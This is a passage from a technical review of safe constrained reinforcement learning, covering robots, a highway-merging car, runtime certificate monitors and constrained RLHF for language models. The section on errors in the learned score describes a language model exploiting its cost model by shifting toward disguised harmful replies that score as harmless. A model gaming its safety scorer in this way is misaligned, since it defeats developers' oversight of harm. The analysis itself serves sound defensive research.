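| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Safe EWC did well on the running tasks. With the ant, its cost was 312, compared with 801 to 1,010 for the three other constrained methods, with about the same reward.

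The arm's results are harder to interpret. The PID method had the lowest cost, but it almost never completed a task, and an arm that stays away from the button is unlikely to tip the mug. Its forgetting score is also uninformative, because an agent can't forget a task it never learned. Experience replay, which mixes old data into training, had a similar problem on the cheetah. It had the least forgetting, 0.17, and a cost of only 667, but its reward was 505 because the robot barely ran, which gave it little chance to exceed the speed limit. The arm's costs also varied widely. For PPO, the standard deviation across runs and tasks was more than twice the mean, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

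Safe EWC's fixed penalty of 5 units of reward per unit of cost may explain its poor success with the arm. A speeding cheetah loses a moderate 5 units of reward per step, but a mug lying on its side has a cost of 90, so the arm loses 450 per step, which may be prohibitive.

Changes of task also caused violations, even though the safety rule stayed the same. CPO's cost jumped both when the arm first switched from the faucet to the button and when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it also attempted less. Coursey and colleagues conclude that future methods should explicitly preserve knowledge about safety. Their own attempt to do this, by protecting the weights associated with low costs, failed. Its cost on the cheetah was 6,294, nearly as high as PPO's.

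They also tried moving Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The cost rose to 6,423, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. But every printed digit matches the results of the same method with no cost penalty, so the penalty probably had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, and adding a fixed number to a loss doesn't change its gradient.

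### Limits that tighten in advance

Three papers by the same researcher propose tightening limits before a change causes harm. All three use a simulated car that merges onto a highway while traffic conditions change.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, combines three rules. The first requires larger gaps when the program expects denser or more aggressive traffic. The second tightens the limits when conditions are likely to change faster than the agent has coped with before. The third divides the remaining cost budget among the remaining steps:

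allowed cost = (budget left / steps left) / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

R is the predicted risk, ρ is the predicted speed of change divided by the speed the agent can handle, and α and β set how strongly the rule reacts. With 10 units left for 100 steps, the car may use 0.1 units per step, or 0.05 if the predicted risk doubles the denominator. If every violation uses 1 unit, both thresholds forbid all violations, although the remaining budget would allow ten. The simple per-step cap in Chow and colleagues' grid experiment had the same drawback.

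Over 30 runs, the average number of violations was 165 without limits, 4.8 with fixed limits and 1.6 with adaptive ones. Fixed limits achieved 98% of the total reduction. The adaptive limits lowered the reward by a further 8%, from 119 to 110. A stricter fixed limit might have done as well, but Tomashevskiy didn't test one. But the adaptive car kept slightly less clearance on average, which suggests it wasn't just more cautious everywhere. The program that detects traffic conditions reads them directly from the simulator, so the experiment leaves out the delay and errors of real detection.

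The second paper, Tomashevskiy's *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), focuses on the speed of change. A neural network summarises recent traffic as a point in an abstract space and predicts how far the point will move. The program compares this distance with the agent's capacity to adapt. It estimates that capacity from past changes after which the violation rate returned to an acceptable level. If the predicted distance is larger, the program tightens the threshold and replaces risky actions.

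The capacity estimate leaves out failures. Suppose the agent recovered from 10 changes of size 3 but not from 90 others of the same size. The formula uses only the 10 successes, so it could still set the capacity at 3.

In the 1,000 steps after a change, the full method reduced the violation rate from 6.9% to 4.4%. Replacing risky actions without adjusting the learning gave 5.1%, and the confidence intervals of these two versions overlap. But traffic conditions changed with probability ½ at every step, so each window contained about 500 further changes, and the results can't show how quickly the agent recovers from one change. The results for the version that only replaces actions are also inconsistent. Its highest violation rate in any 1,000-step window is reported as 3.35%, which is lower than the 5.1% average over some of those windows, and a maximum can't be lower than an average. The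 paper doesn't report how well the car performed its task.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, predicts traffic conditions several episodes ahead. The program allows for a range of likely conditions around each forecast, estimates a pessimistic clearance for several possible manoeuvres, and brakes if none looks safe. With frequent changes between episodes, the collision rates were:

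| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% |
| Fixed limit | 6.72% |
| Limit based on current conditions | 2.74% |
| Forecasts without calibrated uncertainty | 2.03% |
| Full method | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone added little to knowing the current conditions. Calibrating the forecasts' uncertainty helped more, although the exact sizes of these gains are unreliable with only three random seeds. Forecasting is also more useful for changes a program can learn to expect, such as ice in December, than for changes it can't predict from past traffic, such as a new school.

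The method also reduced collisions on three other road layouts. The summary of these tests seems to swap the merging and highway rows, because the detailed merging results average to the figures listed for the highway. If so, the method's highest collision rate, 1.88% of episodes, came from the unfamiliar highway layout, not the merging task it trained on.

The paper proves that the car keeps its clearance for n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that conditions fall outside the predicted range and q is the chance that a clearance estimate is too high at any one step. With α = 5%, q = 1% and n = 10, the guarantee is 85%. Over 100 steps, the bound on the probability of a violation is 105%, so it guarantees nothing.

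### Testing a certificate during operation

An operator can also test continuously whether a certificate still holds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for barrier functions, which are closely related to Lyapunov functions. A barrier function B is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If its expected value never rises from one step to the next, a run that starts in s₀ reaches an unsafe state with probability at most B(s₀).

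The monitor starts each run with a score of 1. After every step it multiplies the score by:

1 + b × (B(new state) − B(old state))

The monitor chooses b before it sees the new state, and makes b larger if B has recently been rising. It keeps b at or below 1/B(old state) so that the score can't become negative. While the certificate is valid, the expected score never rises, and the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the monitor sounds the alarm when the score reaches 20. The operator can look at the score after every step without raising this rate, whereas the earlier tests required a fixed number of episodes. For a limit on cost, c + L(new state) − L(old state) replaces the change in B, where L is the Lyapunov function.

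Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm with six kinds of fault, such as a constant push or commands rotated by 180°. Without the monitor, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. With the monitor's alarm set to lock the joints, the arm left the workspace in 19. For this test they used a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10, which catches faults sooner than a constant threshold of 10 but raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to 27%. With the constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. The alarm never went off in runs without a fault.

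In some of the remaining failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the score had time to rise. Stopping the arm also left most tasks unfinished. The arm completed the task in about 6% of the faulty runs, and in 56% after the researchers used the recorded data to correct its actions. An alarm also doesn't mean that an accident is near. In another test system, 47% of runs set off the alarm because the certificate was wrong, but none became unsafe.

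The delivery robot's operator can keep a similar score for the fast route. If near-collisions occur independently at a steady rate, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution. After a day on the fast route with x near-collisions, the monitor multiplies the score by (7/4)ˣ × e⁻³. This factor averages 1 if the expected cost is still 4, and less if the expected cost is below 4. A day with 7 near-collisions multiplies the score by 2.5, so the score passes 20 after four such days. The robot uses the fast route one day in three, so this takes about 12 days, whereas an operator with a thermometer could react on the first morning. Over those 12 days, the robot exceeds its limit by a total of about 12 units.

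### A procedure for operators

1. Choose a fallback policy before deployment and test it in the worst conditions it may face. The slow route is a good fallback if ice affects only the fast one. If ice can make both dangerous, the robot has to stay home. The switch itself must also be safe, since an arm can lock its joints but a drone can't turn off its motors in the air.

2. Monitor the cost of each important choice separately, along with known causes of danger such as temperature. Ice raises the robot's overall average from 2 to 3, but it raises the fast route's average from 4 to 7, which is easier to detect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that combining monitors for sudden inconsistencies and for slow progress allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than either kind alone. This step assumes that the change affects something the monitors measure.

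3. Check the cost sensor independently. Snow on a camera can hide near-collisions, so the recorded cost falls just as the danger rises. An adaptive multiplier would then fall too and encourage the robot to take more risks. An unexplained drop in cost should therefore also set off an alarm.

4. Switch to the fallback at the first alarm, using a threshold chosen in advance. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) gives a rule for power grids. It measures the learned policy's uncertainty in a set of critical situations and sets the threshold so that it misses only a chosen share of them. A conventional optimiser takes over whenever the uncertainty reaches the threshold. The rule assumes that new dangers cause as much uncertainty as those in the calibration data, and any fallback works only if the alarm comes early enough.

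5. Before returning to a learned policy, test it on new episodes in the new conditions, and repeat the test after any retraining. At one trip a day, the ice would melt long before the robot completed the 600 test episodes calculated earlier. The operator could test on a track, share the trips among many robots, or keep to the slow route until spring. The results apply only while conditions stay as they were during the test.

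6. Plan how to find out when the danger has passed. The robot can test the fast route occasionally, as it did with the unknown road. If that route's expected cost is at most 10, trying it on one day in nine and going slow otherwise keeps the overall expected cost within 2. This assumes that the operator has not underestimated the worst case and that the slow route's cost is still 1.

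## Limiting harmful output when training language models

A chatbot can do harm by answering a question well, for example by giving a would-be poisoner an accurate recipe. Developers can treat this as a constrained MDP with a single step, in which the user's prompt is the state, the whole reply is the action, helpfulness is the reward and harmfulness is the cost. Neural networks trained to imitate human judgements score both helpfulness and harmfulness, so the constraint limits a learned score of harmfulness.

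### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to raise the predicted reward. A single comparison can involve both helpfulness and harmfulness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so an annotator who must pick one reply has to decide how to weigh the two.

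In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the replies to each prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The reward model r learns from the helpfulness rankings through a standard formula for choices:

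P(reply A beats reply B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The cost model c is trained on the harm rankings in the same way, and also on the safety labels, which set its zero point. A reply with score c has a predicted probability σ(c) of being harmful, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of −3 means about 5%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to score at most 0. Because this is hard to enforce, they limited the average score instead and adjusted the multiplier with the primal-dual loop described earlier. Their d has the opposite sign to the one used here. The average score is a poor measure of the share of harmful replies. With a limit of −3, a model would pass if all its replies scored −3, with about 5% predicted to be harmful, or if half scored −10 and half scored 4, with 49% predicted to be harmful.

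The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often complied with harmful requests. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the current model, added the successful prompts to the training set, and collected new judgements. On the evaluation prompts, the share of replies that people flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human ratings, the final model scored 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

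Since the prompts and the scoring models changed along with the multiplier, these figures don't show how much the constraint contributed. A comparison with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence. The extreme penalties came at the expense of either helpfulness or safety, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusted multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Alpaca-7B is long out of date, but much of the later research still uses this project's data and scoring models. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text.

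### A formula for the best policy

Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, the version they had before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the text fluent and the replies similar to those the scoring models have seen. It is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies y from the new policy π. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. For one prompt and a fixed multiplier λ, training should maximise:

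Σ π(y) [ r(y) − λc(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

The best policy has an exact formula. Multiply the reference probability of each reply by the exponential of its net reward divided by β, then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) − λc(y) = β ln(π_λ(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the sum above leaves:

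β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique best policy. The entropy bonus in the section on training is the special case in which the reference gives every reply the same probability.

Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

D(λ) = λd + β E[ln Z]

The slope of the dual function is d − J_c(π_λ), the unused part of the limit. This slope never falls as λ rises, because its derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by β. The cost of π_λ therefore never rises with λ, so bisection can find the right multiplier. Z is an average over the reference model's replies, so the search needs only a sample of those replies and their scores.

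Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two replies equally often. One has reward 2 and harm 1, and the other has reward 1 and harm 0. Under π_λ, the odds of the harmful reply are exp(2 − λ)/exp(1), or exp(1 − λ). With no limit, λ is 0 and the model gives the harmful reply 73% of the time. A harm limit of 0.2 requires odds of 1 to 4, so λ = 1 + ln 4, or about 2.39. The average reward falls from 1.73 to 1.2.

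Of this 2.39, 1 offsets the harmful reply's extra reward, and the other 1.39 offsets the penalty for departing from the reference model, which gives that reply half the time. With β = 0.1, the same replies and limit give λ = 1.14. The multiplier therefore depends on how strongly the developer keeps the model close to its reference, as well as on the trade-off between helpfulness and harm. As β approaches 0, λ approaches 1, where the two replies have equal reward after the harm penalty is subtracted, as the delivery robot's routes do.

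*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this shortcut to find λ first and then trains the language model only once. The trained model may not reach π_λ, in which case a λ that is correct for the formula can still leave the model above its limit.

### Choosing between replies without retraining

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, do not train the language model. They calculate λ from a small set of prompts. When the model is in use, it writes N replies to each prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc, a method developers call best-of-N sampling.

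They tested it on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, a set of human judgements. The calculated multiplier for Llama was 0.6. Lower values led to output that exceeded the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. On 1,024 test prompts, separate scoring models rated best-of-N more helpful than SafeDPO, a method that retrains the model, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best results overall.

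GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave almost the same ratings at multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it rates overall quality rather than helpfulness and harmlessness separately, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This is plausible, but the multiplier might also be changing features that affect only the scoring models' ratings. Human ratings would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

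The paper treats the calculated multiplier as exact for methods that choose between complete replies, but best-of-N doesn't sample from π_λ. In the example with two replies, best-of-N returns the harmful one only if all N samples are harmful. This happens 25% of the time for N = 2 and 6% for N = 4, both at λ = 2.39 and at every other multiplier above 1. The developer therefore has to measure the cost of the best-of-N policy itself, as the paper does in its experiments.

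A theorem bounds the error in λ when the program estimates it from finitely many prompts, with K replies to each. The theorem assumes bounded scores and a dual function that curves by at least a fixed amount. One term in the bound shrinks only as 1/√K and has a huge constant. For the two-reply example, with multipliers up to 3, bringing that term below 0.1 takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ replies per prompt. The experiments provide much stronger evidence than the theorem does that a small sample is enough.

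### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, rearranges the formula for the best policy to express reward in terms of the policy. Without a cost, the formula implies that the difference in reward between two replies equals the difference in their values of β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A developer can substitute this into the formula for human choices and train the language model on the comparisons without a reward model.

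A constraint complicates this, because nobody has compared replies by their net reward r − λc. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve the problem in two stages. They first train a model π_r on the helpfulness comparisons alone. They then train the final model π on the harm comparisons, using the fact that at the optimum:

c(A) − c(B) = (β/λ) [ ln(π_r(A)/π(A)) − ln(π_r(B)/π(B)) ]

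In the two-reply example, the odds of the harmful reply are e under π_r and ¼ under π. The right side is then (1 + ln 4)/2.39 = 1, the true difference in harm. The method trains two models, one fewer than Safe RLHF. Most of the experiments fit on one graphics processor.

Du and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and used the Safe RLHF data. With λ fixed at 3, their model averaged 0.14 for helpfulness and −10.6 for harm on the test prompts. With only 1% of the helpfulness comparisons, the scores were −0.69 and −12.1. They also adjusted λ during 20 further training steps. According to their table, this version scored −9.96 for helpfulness and 3.05 for harm at the chosen limit of 1.495, which is worse on both measures than λ = 3, although they describe it as a clear improvement. They report that Safe RLHF's final model outperformed both versions on these prompts.

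The same table shows that a limit on a learned score is, by itself, a poor guide to how harmful the output will be. One cost model enforced the limit during training, and another measured the harm afterward. Raising the limit from 1.4 to 1.6 changed the measured harm from −2.5 to 5.6.

### Making the last policy converge

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, reduce the oscillation described in the section on training by basing each update on a prediction of the next gradient. For the multiplier, their program replaces the current gradient g with 2g minus the previous gradient. When g is shrinking, this weakens the update before the multiplier overshoots, much like the derivative term in a PID controller.

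In a test problem with one prompt and two replies, the standard updates oscillated while the new ones settled on the best policy. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts from the Safe RLHF data. The new method met the safety limit and scored better on average than the standard one for both helpfulness and safety. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that make the standard method unstable. Their step sizes were about 5 times as large for the policy and 12 times as large for the multiplier as those Du and colleagues list for Safe RLHF's final model. The test shows that prediction helps with large step sizes, but it doesn't show that prediction beats a well-tuned standard method.

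| Work | What the theorem covers | Main assumptions | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | The estimated λ is close to the best one, with high probability | Bounded scores, a strictly feasible policy, a dual function with enough curvature | Best-of-N sampling |
| Du and colleagues | A policy drawn at random from all training rounds comes close to the best return and to the limit | Human choices follow the formula with σ, a strictly feasible policy and a known cap on λ, new human labels in every round | The final model, with a fixed λ or 20 steps of adjustment by a learned cost model |
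| Li and colleagues | The last policy approaches the best one, or for a neural network, a region around it | Bounded scores, a strictly feasible policy, a minimum probability for every reply | Prediction for the multiplier only, with standard policy updates |

Some of these assumptions hold only formally. A language model does give every reply a positive probability, but a 100-word reply in which each word has a probability of ½ has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Du and colleagues' bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible pairs of prompt and reply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ replies of 100 pieces, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a real model.

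### Harm concentrated in one category

Suppose a tenth of the prompts ask for help with fraud, and the model answers every one of them harmfully and all other prompts safely. If each harmful reply counts as 1 and each safe reply as 0, the average is 0.1, so the model passes a limit of 0.2 although it has no protection against fraud.

Optimisation alone can produce such a policy. Suppose that on nine tenths of the prompts the harmful reply scores 1 higher for helpfulness than the safe one, as in the earlier example, and on the remaining tenth it scores 6 higher. With β = 1 and a single limit of 0.2, the best multiplier is about 3.03. The best policy then answers harmfully on 12% of the ordinary prompts and 95% of the remaining tenth. Because the same multiplier applies to every prompt, the policy allows the most harm where harmful replies score highest for helpfulness.

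A separate limit for each category prevents this. Setting both limits at 0.2 gives a multiplier of 2.39 for the ordinary prompts and 7.39 for the others, and 20% of the replies in each category are harmful. The limits also remain valid if the mix of prompts changes. Under the single limit, the average harm in the first example would triple to 0.3 if fraud requests rose from 10% of traffic to 30%, even if the model stayed the same.

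Setting a separate limit for each category requires more testing. By the Hoeffding formula in the section on testing, estimating the rate of harmful replies to within five percentage points takes about 600 labelled replies for one category. For 14 categories, with 95% confidence that all the estimates hold together, it takes about 1,130 replies per category, or 15,800 in total. A category can also hide a dangerous subcategory that nobody thought to separate.

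Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, go further by applying the limit to every reply. They call the cancellation described earlier, where safe replies offset unsafe ones, "safety compensation". Their method counts negative costs as zero, so the multiplier keeps rising as long as some replies are unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the ordinary constraint didn't make it safer, but training with the new one reduced the number of unsafe replies.

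Peng and colleagues prove that their problem is equivalent to requiring every reply to be safe. A language model can't fully meet that requirement if it gives every possible reply, including harmful ones, some probability. The average of the positive costs then stays above zero for any finite multiplier. In practice, the method applies an increasing penalty to replies that the cost model scores as unsafe.

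### Errors in the learned score

In the second round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified only 84.5% of test replies as safe or harmful. As with the delivery robot's faulty sensor, training moves the language model towards replies whose harm the cost model underestimates.

Adding a third reply to the example shows how. The reference model gives the safe reply and the harmful one 49.5% of the time each, and in the remaining 1% it gives a disguised version of the harmful reply. This version also earns 2, but the cost model scores its harm as 0. With a limit of 0.2 and β = 1, the disguised reply rises from 1% to 4%. With β = 0.1 it rises to 80%, so nearly all replies are harmful while the measured harm is still exactly 0.2. The multiplier is only 0.53, compared with 1.14 without the disguised reply, because the model can now reduce its measured harm without losing reward. A large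 β limits this exploitation by keeping the model close to the reference model, but it also preserves the reference model's faults.

A cost model can rank replies well and still enforce the wrong limit. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, notes that when the multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the measured average equals the limit, d. If the measured average is too high by b, the true average is d − b. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model for images and text, with limits of 10% on harmful replies and 10% on refusals of harmless requests. The scoring model overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier for refusals kept rising although the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and this pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm.

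Han corrected the averages with labels from a stronger language model. About 200 labels for each kind of score reduced the error to about one percentage point. On 1,037 adversarial prompts, the harmful share was 8.9% without limits, 7.6% with uncorrected limits and 4.8% with corrected ones. On 100 harmless prompts, refusals rose from 1.3% without limits to 4% with them. On another set of attacks, which the model had not seen in training, the limits reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above the 10% limit, which applied only to the training prompts.

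Han also found that a common training method can cancel the multiplier's effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several replies to one prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. On a harmful prompt in Han's setup, raising λ scales the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the update stays the same. In three runs the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was 10.2%, no better than without limits. Standardising reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier prevents this, and Han used that version for the 7.6% and 4.8% results.

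### Conservative estimates and new judgements

A developer can allow for errors by assuming that harm is higher than the cost model predicts. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each safety margin from human judgements and uses the low end of its confidence interval. The method aims to keep every policy within the limits during training, including those used only for exploration. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and offers one that holds with high probability. The limit still applies to the learned score, so the guarantee accounts for sampling error but doesn't cover disguised harmful replies that the cost model scores as harmless.

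In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train against the worst case in a set of plausible scoring functions. This would guard against the disguised reply if at least one function in the set scored it as harmful. Their only language-model test used a model with 70 million parameters and varied the multiplier, not the harm scores, so it doesn't show whether the approach works against errors in the cost model.

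Collecting new judgements addresses the problem more directly, provided that people judge what the current model writes. In the example with β = 0.1, a random sample of 100 replies from the reference model would contain about one disguised reply, while a sample of the same size from the trained model would contain about 80. Dai and colleagues did this in each round of Safe RLHF. Han likewise took labelled replies from throughout a training run, because the error in the harm score changed as the model learned.

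Retraining on these judgements changes the language model again, and the cost model may misjudge its new replies. Developers therefore also need people to label replies from the finished model. Dai and colleagues did this after the third round, so their figure of 2.45% comes from human judgements and not from the cost model used in training.
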